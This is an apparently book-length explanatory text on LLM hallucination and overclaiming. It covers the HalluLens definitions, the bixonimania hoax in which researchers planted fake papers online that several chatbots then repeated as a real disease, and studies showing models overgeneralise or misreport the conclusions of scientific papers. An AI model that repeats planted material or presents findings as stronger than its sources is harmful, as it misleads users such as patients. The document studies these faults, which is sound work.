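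A second search helps, but less than it seems to. Two independent searches that each find 80 percent of existing items would together miss only 4 percent, but two web search engines are far from independent. They cover many of the same pages, and neither will find a book listed only in a printed catalogue.

A checker can measure how good a search is by running it on items of the same kind that are known to exist and counting how many it finds. The test items should be as obscure as the doubtful one, because a search that always finds bestsellers may still miss most local histories.

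A checker who can't find an item can conclude that it was made up if a real one would almost certainly have left a record, the checker has searched the place that keeps such records, and the same search has found comparable items that are real. American court decisions come close to meeting this standard, since legal databases hold nearly all the published ones and a citation gives the volume and page to look at. A provincial cricket ground in Afghanistan doesn't meet it, at least for annotators who make only a quick web search, so the accurate report is "not found", with a note of where they looked.

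How sure the checker needs to be also depends on how the result will be used. A reader choosing books can drop a title that has a 35 percent chance of being fake, but a court needs to be far more certain before it fines a lawyer.

### The training data or the world

All these checks compare a claim with some record of the world. In *HalluLens*, a benchmark from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue that "hallucination" should refer only to output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text in its prompt. They treat whether the output matches the world as a separate question, which they call factuality.

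In an example from Bang and colleagues, a user asks when the latest Summer Olympics took place. The model's training data ends in September 2023, and it answers that the Games were in Tokyo in July and August 2021. By December 2024 this was wrong, because Paris had hosted the 2024 Games. The researchers count the answer as a failure of factuality but not as a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. If the model had answered "Cape Town", which has never hosted the Games, that would have been a hallucination.

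A true answer can also be a hallucination on this view. Bang and colleagues imagine a prompt containing a document that says the 2024 Games took place on Mars. The user asks where the document says they took place, and the model answers "Paris". Although the answer is true, it contradicts the document.

Bang and colleagues give an example of fabrication in which a user asks about a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse and the model describes its unique collection of novels. They explain that the shop doesn't exist and so isn't in the training data, which means the model should have recognised that it had no information.

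The main argument for the distinction is that the two problems need different remedies. Teaching a model to abstain would stop it from describing Storyhouse but wouldn't give it information about the Paris Games. Giving it an up-to-date document would correct its answer about the Games. A developer who counts both as hallucinations can't tell from the total which to work on. Bang and colleagues also point out that people can disagree about what is true, whereas the training data is a fixed body of text.

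Few developers publish what their leading models trained on, so outsiders usually can't check whether the training data supports a statement. Even a developer with full access would have to search all of it for a supporting passage. *HalluLens* takes its questions about real things from Wikipedia, which Bang and colleagues assume most advanced models have trained on. To get questions that no training data could answer, they ask about things that don't exist. Both are reasonable substitutes for inspecting the data, but the researchers are still inferring what it contains from facts about the world.

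The definition is also very lenient about false claims that come from the training data. Bang and colleagues don't count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, even if the statement is controversial. Some web pages claim that the Moon landings were fake, so a model that trained on those pages and repeated the claim would not be hallucinating under this definition.

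The world is the right reference for judging an answer, because that is what users care about. Someone who asks about the latest Summer Olympics wants to hear about Paris, even if "Tokyo" accurately reflects text from 2023. The training data is more useful for explaining how the model arrived at an answer, and mostly to people who can examine the data.

Under another definition, introduced earlier, a human expert judges the statements, and only unhedged ones can count as hallucinations. The Tokyo answer would count as a hallucination because it is incorrect and unhedged. The Storyhouse answer would count as unverified, even if the expert couldn't rule out that such a shop existed. "I have no record of a bookshop by that name, though there may be one" would not count as a hallucination, because it is hedged.

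If the fault is a missing qualification, the checker doesn't have to prove that Storyhouse doesn't exist, which is hard to do for a small shop. The checker only has to show that the model presented as known something a competent person couldn't confirm. But a model could then avoid the fault by hedging everything. "There may be a book called *Cognitive Foundations of Social Behavior*" would still send a student to the library for nothing, and the student couldn't tell from the word "may" that the model had made up the title.

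Relying on experts also means that the reference source is somebody's memory. The researchers who proposed this definition compared a doctor's answers with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. The doctor cited no sources, and when they pressed him to say what he would cite, he answered "med school". The automatic measures they tried rated his answers as more likely to contain hallucinations than the model's, partly because doctors don't cite studies when they talk to patients. The researchers dismissed that result as obviously wrong. But anyone who disputed the doctor's verdict on a claim would have no document to check it against.

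### Bixonimania

The calculation with Bayes' rule assumed that a search never finds something that doesn't exist. In 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team deliberately created an exception. They invented an eye condition called bixonimania, which was supposedly caused by blue light from screens and turned the eyelids pink or dark, and put fake evidence for it online.

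She described the design in an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She had been teaching students where language models get their data and wanted a case they could trace from a loose mention online to a disease in a chatbot's answers. She knew that developers train models on Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, so she spread mentions of the disease across several sources and invented a university and a researcher to make the material look credible. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that the team published two posts on the blogging site Medium and two preprints, which are papers that have not been peer-reviewed.

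The team made it easy for a human reader to tell that the papers were fake. The lead author was Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, which translates roughly as "lying loser". One paper stated that it was entirely made up, as were its 50 participants. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the funders included the Sideshow Bob Foundation. The disease's name was also a clue. Osmanovic Thunström explained in *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper To Vima, that any doctor should have known that no eye condition would be called a "mania".

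Several chatbots presented bixonimania as a real disease anyway. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light and recommended seeing an eye specialist. OpenAI's ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of the questions named the disease, and others were about discoloured eyelids.

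In Osmanovic Thunström's early tests, when she asked a chatbot only about symptoms, it would first suggest conjunctivitis and allergies. After she ruled those out and mentioned blue light and long hours in front of a screen, it would go through other conditions before suggesting bixonimania.

The dates make it harder to say what caused the earliest answers. To Vima dates Copilot's answer to 13 April 2024. The first preprint appeared on 26 April, according to Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*, so it can't have influenced that answer. The blog posts could have, probably through live web search, since developers rarely retrain a model within weeks. Copilot may also have answered without drawing on any of the planted material. Its remark contains no detail from that material, and a model can describe an unfamiliar name as an intriguing rare condition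 without any source, much as the model in the *HalluLens* example described Storyhouse. Gemini's mention of blue light is better evidence that the planted material influenced an answer, unless the question had already mentioned blue light. Asking the same chatbots about a second invented disease, with nothing about it online, would have helped to separate the two explanations. Neither Scientific American nor Smithsonian magazine mentions such a comparison.

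Definitions of hallucination differ on whether it includes cases where a chatbot repeated the planted material. For Bang and colleagues, a model that repeats what its training data or retrieved pages contain is not hallucinating, however false the content. Their reasoning about Storyhouse also fails here, because bixonimania doesn't exist but did appear in the data. Osmanovic Thunström, not the model, made up the disease. A reader with sore eyes is misinformed whether or not the error counts as hallucination. A checker that compared the chatbot's claim with the web in the summer of 2024 would have found two papers supporting it.

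Given all the clues, experts should have recognised the fake papers, but at least once they did not. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, by three dermatologists, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, cited one of them in a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes. The study appeared in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, in November 2024 and, by Osmanovic Thunström's account, described bixonimania as an emerging condition. She believes the citation made language models treat the disease as more credible. This is plausible, but she gives no measurements from before and after the citation.

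The journal's editor-in-chief withdrew the article in March 2026. *Retraction* (2026) cites three irrelevant references, including one to "a fictitious disease", as the reason and records that Banchhor and colleagues disagree. They may have cited the preprint without reading it closely. Even so, for 16 months a checker that accepted only peer-reviewed sources would have found support for the disease.

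Chatbots' answers about bixonimania have since reversed. In March 2026 Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, still described it as an emerging disease, while ChatGPT described it as probably made up or on the fringe of medicine. About a month later, after *Nature* had reported on the hoax, a Straight Arrow News reporter asked Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT about dark circles and sore, itchy eyes. None mentioned bixonimania, and when the reporter asked about it by name, all three answered that it was not a real disease.

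Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real* reports that Google said the earlier answers came from older models, and that OpenAI said its current models give safer and more accurate health information. The retest can't show whether the models have become better at spotting planted evidence, because by then a search for bixonimania would have turned up news articles calling it a hoax. A chatbot that repeated whatever it found online would also have answered correctly. A fairer test would use a planted disease that nobody had yet exposed.

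## Overclaiming and opinions stated as fact

When someone asks how to lose weight, a model may answer that the only way is to exercise. Li and colleagues give this answer as an example of an overclaim, which they define as a statement "beyond the scale of factual knowledge". Exercise can help people lose weight, but the word "only" makes the claim false because people can also lose weight by eating less, without exercising.

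Another of their examples is harder to classify. A model is asked whether the protein TMEM27 is a marker for beta cells, the cells in the pancreas that make insulin. It answers that a study suggested that purified human beta cells express the protein and that other pancreatic cells do not. The wording is cautious, since it reports one study and uses the word "suggested". If this is an overclaim, the problem is probably that the answer rules out every other kind of pancreatic cell.

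Mishra et al. and Huang et al., by contrast, define their categories as claims that lack universal validity. Each definition fits its own authors' examples better than the other authors' examples. "Messi is the best soccer player in the world" doesn't go beyond what people know, because no further knowledge about football would settle it. The claim about exercise isn't a matter of personal taste. Abu Ahmad et al. define overclaiming as overstating the scope, exclusivity or certainty of a scientific claim, which covers the exercise example but not the Messi one.

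### Five faults under one label

A claim is too broad if it covers more people, places or conditions than the evidence does. "The only way to lose weight is to exercise" is a special case, because it excludes alternatives that nobody has ruled out.

A claim overstates causation if it presents one thing as the cause of another when the evidence shows only that they occur together. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes a four-step scale for detecting this in news reports: no relationship, an association, a conditional causal statement ("X might cause Y") and a direct causal statement. A news article exaggerates if its claim is higher on the scale than the corresponding claim in the paper it reports.

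False consensus is a claim about what people think. Huang and colleagues give the example of a claim that the Eiffel Tower is "widely recognized" as the start of green architecture. Checking this claim requires finding out both whether the tower started the movement and whether many people think it did, since the answers can differ. For example, many people believe the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, although it isn't.

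Too much certainty means leaving out doubt that the evidence requires, such as by changing "may help" to "helps". The last of the five faults is stating a value judgement as fact, such as calling Messi the best player. Anyone can count his goals, but people have to decide how much goals matter compared with defending, leadership or World Cups.

*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) labels three of these faults separately in its rules for checking medical claims against quotations from a source. "Scope inflation" widens the group of patients, "causal upgrade" turns an association into a cause, and "strength inflation" drops a hedge or turns "may consider" into "should". The checker first decides whether the quotation makes the claim's point at all. If it doesn't, the claim is an "unsupported addition", however sweeping it sounds, which keeps exaggeration separate from material that the model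 added from elsewhere.

One answer can contain several of these faults. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026) examined 14,922 explanations that three models wrote for unusual events in people's sensor data, and scored each on 16 kinds of overreach. Many explanations combined unsupported causes with unsupported context, confidence or diagnoses. The researchers suspect one dataset was risky because it was easy to interpret, with many details a model could build a story from but little evidence about causes.

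### Universal validity and subjective bias

Huang and colleagues' definition requires that a claim not be universally valid and that a subjective bias explain why. Many claims meet only one of these conditions. For example, "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius" is false on a high mountain, where the air pressure is lower, but the error doesn't come from a subjective bias. A model that says this to a mountaineer has only left out that the boiling point depends on air pressure.

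A claim is an overclaim when its wording covers more than its evidence supports, so a checker has to compare the two. A claim doesn't have to apply to everyone to be sound. "Twelve patients at this clinic slept better" is true of those patients and implies nothing about anyone else.

Bias can produce claims that are true for everyone. A fan might keep mentioning that Messi has won the Ballon d'Or, football's best-known individual award, eight times. The fan brings it up out of admiration, but the number is correct. Bias can also produce an ordinary unsupported detail. In another of Huang and colleagues' examples, a model summarises a news item about a Dr. Kim who works on quantum computing and adds that Dr. Kim is from South Korea. The item doesn't mention a nationality; the model had learned to link the name with the country from its training data. Dr. Kim's passport would show whether the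 detail is true, whereas no document could settle the earlier claim about Messi.

"Universal validity" is an awkward standard for opinions because applying it depends on a philosophical dispute that a person checking a chatbot's answers shouldn't have to settle. Some philosophers think "Messi is the best" is true or false like any other statement, so one side of the argument is mistaken. Others think its truth depends on the speaker's standards, and still others think it only expresses admiration. The phrase "lacks universal validity" fits the second view best, since the claim would then hold for some speakers and not for others.

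Almost everyone also accepts some value judgements, such as "Slavery was wrong", and marking a model down for stating that one plainly would be silly. The sentence about Messi is a problem because well-informed people disagree about it and the wording hides their disagreement. This fault is different from claiming more than the evidence supports, so the two need separate definitions. Neither definition needs to mention bias as the cause, because a checker usually can't tell from a sentence why a model produced it.

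### One trial, rewritten

Suppose researchers tested a new drug on 120 people aged 50 to 70 with knee arthritis. A randomly chosen half received the drug, and the rest received a placebo. After eight weeks, average pain on a scale from 0 to 10 had fallen by 2.0 points with the drug and 1.2 points with the placebo. The difference was 0.8 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.5. The researchers also noticed that participants who walked more had less pain.

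An accurate summary would read, "In a trial of 120 people aged 50 to 70 with knee arthritis, those who took the drug for eight weeks reported slightly less pain than those who took a placebo." Each version in the table changes one aspect of these results.

| Rewritten claim | Fault | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| The drug slightly reduces arthritis pain in adults of any age | Too wide a scope | Trials with younger and older adults and with arthritis in other joints |
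| Walking more reduced the participants' pain | Too strong a causal link | A trial that assigns people at random to walk more or less |
| The trial proved that the drug works for knee arthritis | Too much certainty | Several larger trials with consistent results |
| Doctors widely agree that the drug helps | False consensus | A survey of doctors, or guidelines from several medical bodies |
| The relief is well worth the side effects | Value judgement worded as fact | Data on benefits and harms, and each patient's own view of how to weigh them |

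The example of the causal fault had to use a different result from the same trial. "The drug reduced pain" is also a causal claim, but the researchers assigned the drug at random, which justifies such claims. They didn't assign how much people walked, and people may walk more because their knees hurt less. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) lists the parts of a careful answer about such a result: an acknowledgment that the evidence can't establish a cause, a specific obstacle (here, that less pain may lead to more walking) and a proposal for a study that could settle the question.

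*Verifiable by Construction* would class "The drug relieves back pain" as an unsupported addition rather than a claim with too wide a scope, because it replaces the condition in the trial with one that the researchers never studied. "The drug dramatically reduces knee pain" exaggerates the size of the effect. More trials with the same result wouldn't justify it, since 0.8 points out of 10 is not dramatic. The broader definition in *RIGOURATE* (2026), a study of exaggeration in scientific papers, would cover this claim. It calls a claim overstated if the paper's evidence doesn't justify it, and "partially overstated" if the evidence supports only some of its parts.

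### Generic sentences

The table omits "The drug reduces knee pain" because that claim is harder to judge. The sentence leaves open how many patients benefit, how often and by how much. Linguists call such sentences generics, and people often use them without meaning "always". Someone who says that aspirin relieves headaches isn't lying if it sometimes doesn't.

No fixed percentage makes a generic statement true. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie, in "Generics: Cognition and Acquisition" (2008), pointed out that people accept "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" although very few mosquitoes carry it, and reject "Books are paperbacks" although most books are. A checker therefore has no agreed threshold for marking "The drug reduces knee pain" as false.

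Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman, in *Generic Statements Require Little Evidence for Acceptance but Have Powerful Implications* (2010), found that people accept a generic statement about a group even when only a modest share of its members have the property described. But when people learn about a group from a generic statement, they assume that nearly all its members have the property. A writer can therefore make a generic statement in good faith and still give readers an exaggerated idea of the evidence.

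Readers differ in how broadly they interpret generics. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. Each conclusion appeared in one of three forms: a generic ("statins reduce..."), the past tense ("statins reduced...") or a hedged form with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how broadly each conclusion applied on a five-point scale. The researchers also gave the task to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each.

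Across all groups, ratings of how broadly a claim applies were 0.36 points higher for generics than for the past tense, and 0.30 points higher than for the hedged form. Biomedical researchers rated generics 0.48 points lower than laypeople did, and psychologists rated them 0.32 points lower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek 0.53 points higher. The models also rated generics as more credible than laypeople did, by about a point for ChatGPT-5.

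The researchers then asked which wording would best report a statistically significant finding with a medium-sized effect. Of the human participants, 64 percent chose "This study suggests that..." and only 6 percent chose the generic, while ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52 percent of the time. DeepSeek chose "This study suggests" in 56 percent of its answers, even though it had interpreted generics more broadly than any other group. A model's ratings of generics therefore may not reliably predict how it will write, and the summaries that models produce are better evidence.

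### What models do to scientific papers

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 summarised abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and 600 summarised full-length medical articles. Two coders marked a text as "generalised" if it presented at least one result as a generic statement, in the present tense, or as a recommendation. They then compared each summary's mark with that of the original text.

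One abstract reported that weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In its summary, Meta's Llama 3.3 model called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for such patients. It left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, so a doctor who read only the summary would have no reason to ask what happens after six months.

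Across all the abstracts, the models' summaries had twice the odds of being generalised as the originals. All ten models summarised the 100 medical abstracts, so these give the clearest comparison between models. The researchers didn't try the accuracy prompt, which told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies, with every model.

| Text | Generalised, with a simple prompt | Generalised, with the accuracy prompt |
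|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse, and the table mostly shows the same pattern within each company's range, with ChatGPT-4.5 as the exception. However, they used several of the newer models through the companies' websites and the older ones in the table through a programming interface, so the settings weren't identical.

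Peters and Chin-Yee also report that Claude's summaries didn't differ significantly from the abstracts, and recommend Claude for this work. Claude did generalise less than most of the other models, but "no significant difference" is too generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which introduced a generalisation into 22 summaries and removed one from only 2. If both changes were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. Their regression, which also adjusted for other conditions, gave a p-value of 0.064, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

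The paper's most striking figures are odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If a share $p$ of texts is generalised, the odds are

$$\text{odds}=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The odds are $0.20/0.80=0.25$ for the original medical abstracts and $0.89/0.11\approx8.1$ for Llama 3.3's summaries, or about 32 times as high. The paper's adjusted figure is 39, which it describes as 39 times "more likely", but the share rose from 20 to 89 percent, a factor of about four and a half.

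For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarise research for other doctors. The odds that a summary was generalised were 4.85 times as high for the models (95 percent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If 40 percent of the experts' summaries had been generalised, for example, that ratio would mean about 76 percent of the models' summaries were, which is less than twice the experts' share. The difference is still large, though Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that university press officers, who have reasons to promote their institution's research, might do worse than these experts.

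Overall, asking for accuracy raised the odds of a generalised summary by a factor of 1.9 (1.11 to 3.26). An instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the accuracy prompt worked like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they haven't tested this. Length could be a simpler explanation. A summary counted as generalised if it contained even one generalised claim, so if the accuracy prompt produced longer summaries, each had more chances to include one.

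In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Matt Grawitch objects that the study measures changes in wording, not whether the broader claims are unjustified. He argues that abstracts are unusually cautious, whereas readers expect a summary to explain what the findings mean. Researchers themselves generalise much more freely in their papers' discussion sections. Some of the study's examples support him. One abstract stated that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers among adults with obesity, and the study counted DeepSeek's summary as an overgeneralisation because it changed "was" to "is".

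Other examples are hard to defend as interpretation. One team concluded that a procedure on foot veins was safe and that surgeons could perform it successfully on patients with no conventional surgical options. DeepSeek wrote that "the study concluded" it was a safe and effective treatment with significant benefits for saving limbs. Even if the data support that inference, it misreports what the team concluded. A summary can go beyond its source without misreporting it if it makes clear which inferences are its own.

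### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment with models from 2026. Grawitch used their prompts to have ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise their paper. The generalisations did not reliably appear, though he describes this as only an anecdotal check on one article.

Recent work on related tasks suggests that the problem persists. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) studied systems that search for sources and write reports from them. These systems often produced oversimplified conclusions that their cited sources didn't support, partly because they hadn't read those sources thoroughly.

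Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, tested six systems from OpenAI and Anthropic on 40 research questions from papers newly accepted at a conference. He kept those papers out of the search results, so the literature the systems could find should not have contained answers. When asked for a yes-or-no judgement, GPT-6 Astra correctly classed 98 percent of the questions as unstudied, but in its ordinary answers it said so plainly for only 8 percent. The other systems had smaller gaps, but still of at least 30 percentage points.

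Most of the unclear answers acknowledged that a question was open but said earlier work had mostly answered it. One began, "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." The paper it cited had tested different privacy settings and used much more data about each user. Together, the six systems made 43 claims that a cited paper came close to answering the question, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When asked to check the papers separately, the models rejected 31 of those 34.

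The systems made the opposite error less often. On a separate set of questions that researchers had already answered, they said plainly that the answer was known in 88 to 100 percent of cases when the answering paper was available. Zyskind also compared 22 models on identical papers. More capable models made better judgements, but the gap between those judgements and their ordinary answers was larger (its correlation with capability was 0.81). He used two AI models to classify the answers, and 40 questions is a small sample, but misclassification alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as Astra's.

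Zyskind's examples also show that cautious wording doesn't prevent overclaiming. The answer with the hedge "may still be open" still exaggerates how much earlier researchers had done. Many of the broadened claims in the summaries Peters and Chin-Yee studied also included words such as "suggests" or "may". A checker that measures only how confident a sentence sounds will miss these cases.

### Finding opinions in the text

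The best-known method for detecting opinions worded as fact grew out of Wikipedia. Wikipedia's neutrality policy tells editors not to state opinions or seriously contested claims as facts, and not to state facts as opinions. When editors remove biased wording, they often cite this policy in a note, which leaves a record of the sentence before and after the change.

Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky used such edits in 2013 to study biased language. In *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (2020), Pryzant and colleagues built a much larger collection of about 180,000 sentence pairs and trained models to find the biased words and rewrite the sentence. In a headline they use as an example, a politician is "exposed as" unprincipled. "Exposed" presupposes that he is unprincipled, while "described as" would leave the question open. They distinguished this kind of bias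 from loaded wording and from assumptions about groups, such as assuming that a programmer is a man.

The method is useful because it relies on thousands of decisions by editors and needs no theory of what makes a statement subjective. However, it learns to recognise wording and doesn't check evidence. "The drug reduces arthritis pain in adults of all ages" contains no loaded words, so the detector is unlikely to flag it, even if the only trial enrolled people over 50.

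Later language models still have difficulty detecting biased sentences. Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Like an AI*, asked models to pick out sentences that Wikipedia editors had considered biased. The models reached at most 64 percent accuracy on a set where guessing would give 50 percent. They did better at rewriting the sentences, removing 79 percent of the words that the editors had removed, but they also made many other changes.

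### Whose bias it is

In their definition, Huang and colleagues don't specify whose "subjective biases" cause overclaims. They may come from the training text. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee suggests that models may learn to make broad claims from the texts they train on, since human experts also generalise from Western samples to all people. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that AI researchers similarly generalise from particular models to "AI" as a class in 52.5 percent of abstracts evaluating AI models.

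Overclaiming can also begin in the paper a model is summarising. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that papers word their main result more strongly in the conclusion than in the discussion. It warns that models that can read only the abstract may therefore sound too certain. The study covered a small set of journals from one publisher.

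Summaries often contained generalisations that the source papers lacked, so the source papers can't explain all of the overclaiming. Peters and Chin-Yee classed only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts as generalised, compared with 88 of the 100 from general science journals. Models that have learned the usual style of scientific writing may therefore bring it to summaries of medical papers, where authors and editors are more careful.

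A second possible explanation is that the people who rate answers during training prefer ones that sound helpful and widely applicable. Either explanation could account for claims that are too certain or too broad. For contested opinions, a third possibility is that the model repeats the majority view, though it is unclear which group's majority that would be.

*Same question, different history* (2026) reviews earlier evidence that models' default opinions don't represent the world's population. Models' answers to international survey questions lean towards American and European positions, and the cultural values they express resemble those of wealthy English-speaking societies. Most people live elsewhere, so a model can present a view as common sense when most of the world doesn't hold it.

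A model can mislead users by presenting a majority opinion as if it were unanimous. Suppose 60 percent of the relevant training text favours Messi as the best footballer and 40 percent favours someone else. A model that always picks the most likely continuation could answer "Messi" every time, and users would not learn that opinion is divided. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, found a similar pattern in text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When they gave it questions from American opinion polls, it expressed approval of President Biden more than 99 percent of the time, though Americans were deeply divided over him.

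Models can also give different users different answers to a contested question, each stated as fact. *Same question, different history* cites work by Buyl and colleagues (2026), who found that models' portrayals of controversial people depend on which company built the model and on the language of the question. The paper extends this concern to 21 disputes over inventions, covering eleven models and twelve languages. It uses the term "erasure" for an answer that credits one claimant as settled fact and leaves out the others. The invention of radio would be a suitable test, since Italians tend to credit Guglielmo Marconi and Russians Alexander Popov. If a model named Marconi in Italian and Popov in Russian, each reader might notice nothing unusual, and the bias would show up only when someone compared the two answers.

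### Whether overclaims are hallucinations

Mishra and colleagues complain that surveys, including Huang and colleagues', use the word "hallucination" too loosely. They object to broad error types that nobody can trace to a particular stretch of text, not to counting overclaims. The version of Huang and colleagues' survey available to them had no overclaim category yet, and Mishra and colleagues' own classification counts subjective statements as hallucinations.

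This is hard to reconcile with their definition of hallucinations as factual errors or unverified statements. They say subjective statements often contain no facts, and a statement without facts can't be a factual error. It is unverified only because there is nothing in it to verify. The claim about exercise and weight loss is a clear factual error by the same definition, though nothing in it is made up.

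Bang and colleagues exempt statements that the training data support, so their rule lets through overclaims that somebody else has already made. It would easily exempt "Messi is the best player in the world", since many web pages make that claim, and probably the sentence about exercise too. It probably would not exempt the claim about the Eiffel Tower and green architecture, because it seems unlikely that anyone had written that before.

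Bang and colleagues are stricter about summaries. They call an output that the supplied text doesn't support an intrinsic hallucination, so the dulaglutide summary would count. Peters and Chin-Yee agree and call overgeneralisation a subtle form of hallucination. But if the model gave the same sentence to a user who asked about dulaglutide without supplying the paper, Bang and colleagues would not count it as a hallucination as long as some page in the training data made the same claim.

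The argument against calling overclaims hallucinations is that the word suggests something unreal, and most overclaims begin with something real. A reader who hears that a summary contains a hallucination may look for an invented trial and, after finding that the trial is real, trust the rest. But Li and colleagues and Huang and colleagues have good reason to count overclaims as hallucinations. If a patient takes a drug because of an exaggerated claim, the fact that the trial exists doesn't help them, and a test that ignores such claims will make a model look more reliable than it is.

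Any test of factual accuracy should include claims that overstate scope, cause or certainty, because evidence can show that they go too far, but it should label them separately from invented claims. For opinions, the test should check whether informed people disagree and whether the answer makes that disagreement clear. "Many football writers consider Messi the best player ever" passes that check, and it is also a factual claim that a poll of football writers could test.

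## How evaluations count each fault

Most evaluations of long answers have four steps. A program extracts the claims from an answer, retrieves evidence about each one, judges whether the evidence supports it, and combines the verdicts into a score. Researchers usually use language models to extract and judge the claims, because people are slow and expensive. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid people about $4 to check each short biography.

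The score depends heavily on how the evaluation counts claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Suppose a model writes a biography of Lionel Messi that contains ten claims, six of them true and easy to confirm. The other four are the wrong date of birth, which the evidence contradicts; the "airplane kick", which is invented; the singing to his family, which can't be verified; and the statement that he is the best player in the world, which is an opinion. Assume that the judge finds no mention of the kick and marks it "unknown".

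| Rule | Claims counted as faults | Fault rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count only contradicted claims | Date | 1 of 10, or 10% |
| Count every unsupported claim | Date, kick, singing, best player | 4 of 10, or 40% |
| Drop opinions, then count every unsupported claim | Date, kick, singing | 3 of 9, or 33% |
| Count contradicted claims fully and other unsupported claims as half | Date, plus half each for kick, singing and best player | 2.5 of 10, or 25% |

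If the judge marked the kick "false" instead, the first rule would give 20 percent and the last 30 percent, while the other two rates would stay the same.

The counting rule can also change which of two models looks better. Suppose two models each make ten claims. The first gets two facts wrong and invents nothing, while the second gets one fact wrong and invents three books, which the judge marks "unknown". The second model's fault rate is 10 percent if only contradicted claims count and 40 percent if every unsupported claim counts, while the first model's is 20 percent under either rule.

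The half weights come from *HAD*, which compares its detector with an existing one, ANAH-v2. ANAH-v2 has four labels: no hallucination, contradictory, unverifiable and no fact. The comparison required a yes or no, so *HAD* treated the last two labels as 0.5. ANAH-v2 would therefore get only half credit for correctly labeling a harmless greeting "no fact".

### Counting only false statements

Li and colleagues use the first rule in HaluEval 2.0, a benchmark of 8,770 questions. Of these, 3,000 cover general knowledge (the "open domain"), and the rest cover biomedicine, finance, science and education. The researchers had ChatGPT answer each candidate question three times and kept only questions where the answers differed enough in meaning. Models are more likely to be guessing on such questions, and the researchers warn that hallucination rates on the benchmark might be far higher than in ordinary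 use.

GPT-4 judges the statements from memory and can mark them "unknown". Those statements stay in the total, so they lower the rate just as true ones do. If GPT-4 marked the nonexistent book on social cognitive theory "unknown", the book would affect the score as a real one would, even though Li and colleagues list it as a hallucination. Many fabrications could go uncounted this way, because a judge working from memory cannot look up an unfamiliar title.

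The benchmark has two rates. For $n$ answers, where answer $i$ contains $m_i$ statements and GPT-4 marks $h_i$ of them false, they are

$$\text{micro}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{h_i}{m_i}\qquad\qquad\text{macro}=\frac{\text{number of answers with }h_i\ge1}{n}$$

The Messi biography would add 10 percent to the micro average but would count as a full hallucinated answer in the macro rate. The table gives some published results, all for models from 2023 or earlier.

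| Model | Biomedicine, micro | Biomedicine, macro | Open domain, micro | Open domain, macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.6% | 14.7% | 13.2% | 47.2% |
| Claude 2 | 7.2% | 28.8% | 12.6% | 39.2% |
| text-davinci-002 | 15.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 44.5% |
| text-davinci-003 | 14.3% | 46.4% | 25.3% | 70.5% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 20.4% | 58.7% | 32.6% | 81.0% |

OpenAI's two text-davinci models have almost the same micro rate in the open domain, but their macro rates differ by 26 points. Answer length is a likely reason. Li and colleagues note that some models write shorter answers with fewer facts, which gives them fewer chances to include a false one. Claude 2 has low rates in the open domain because it refused to answer many questions.

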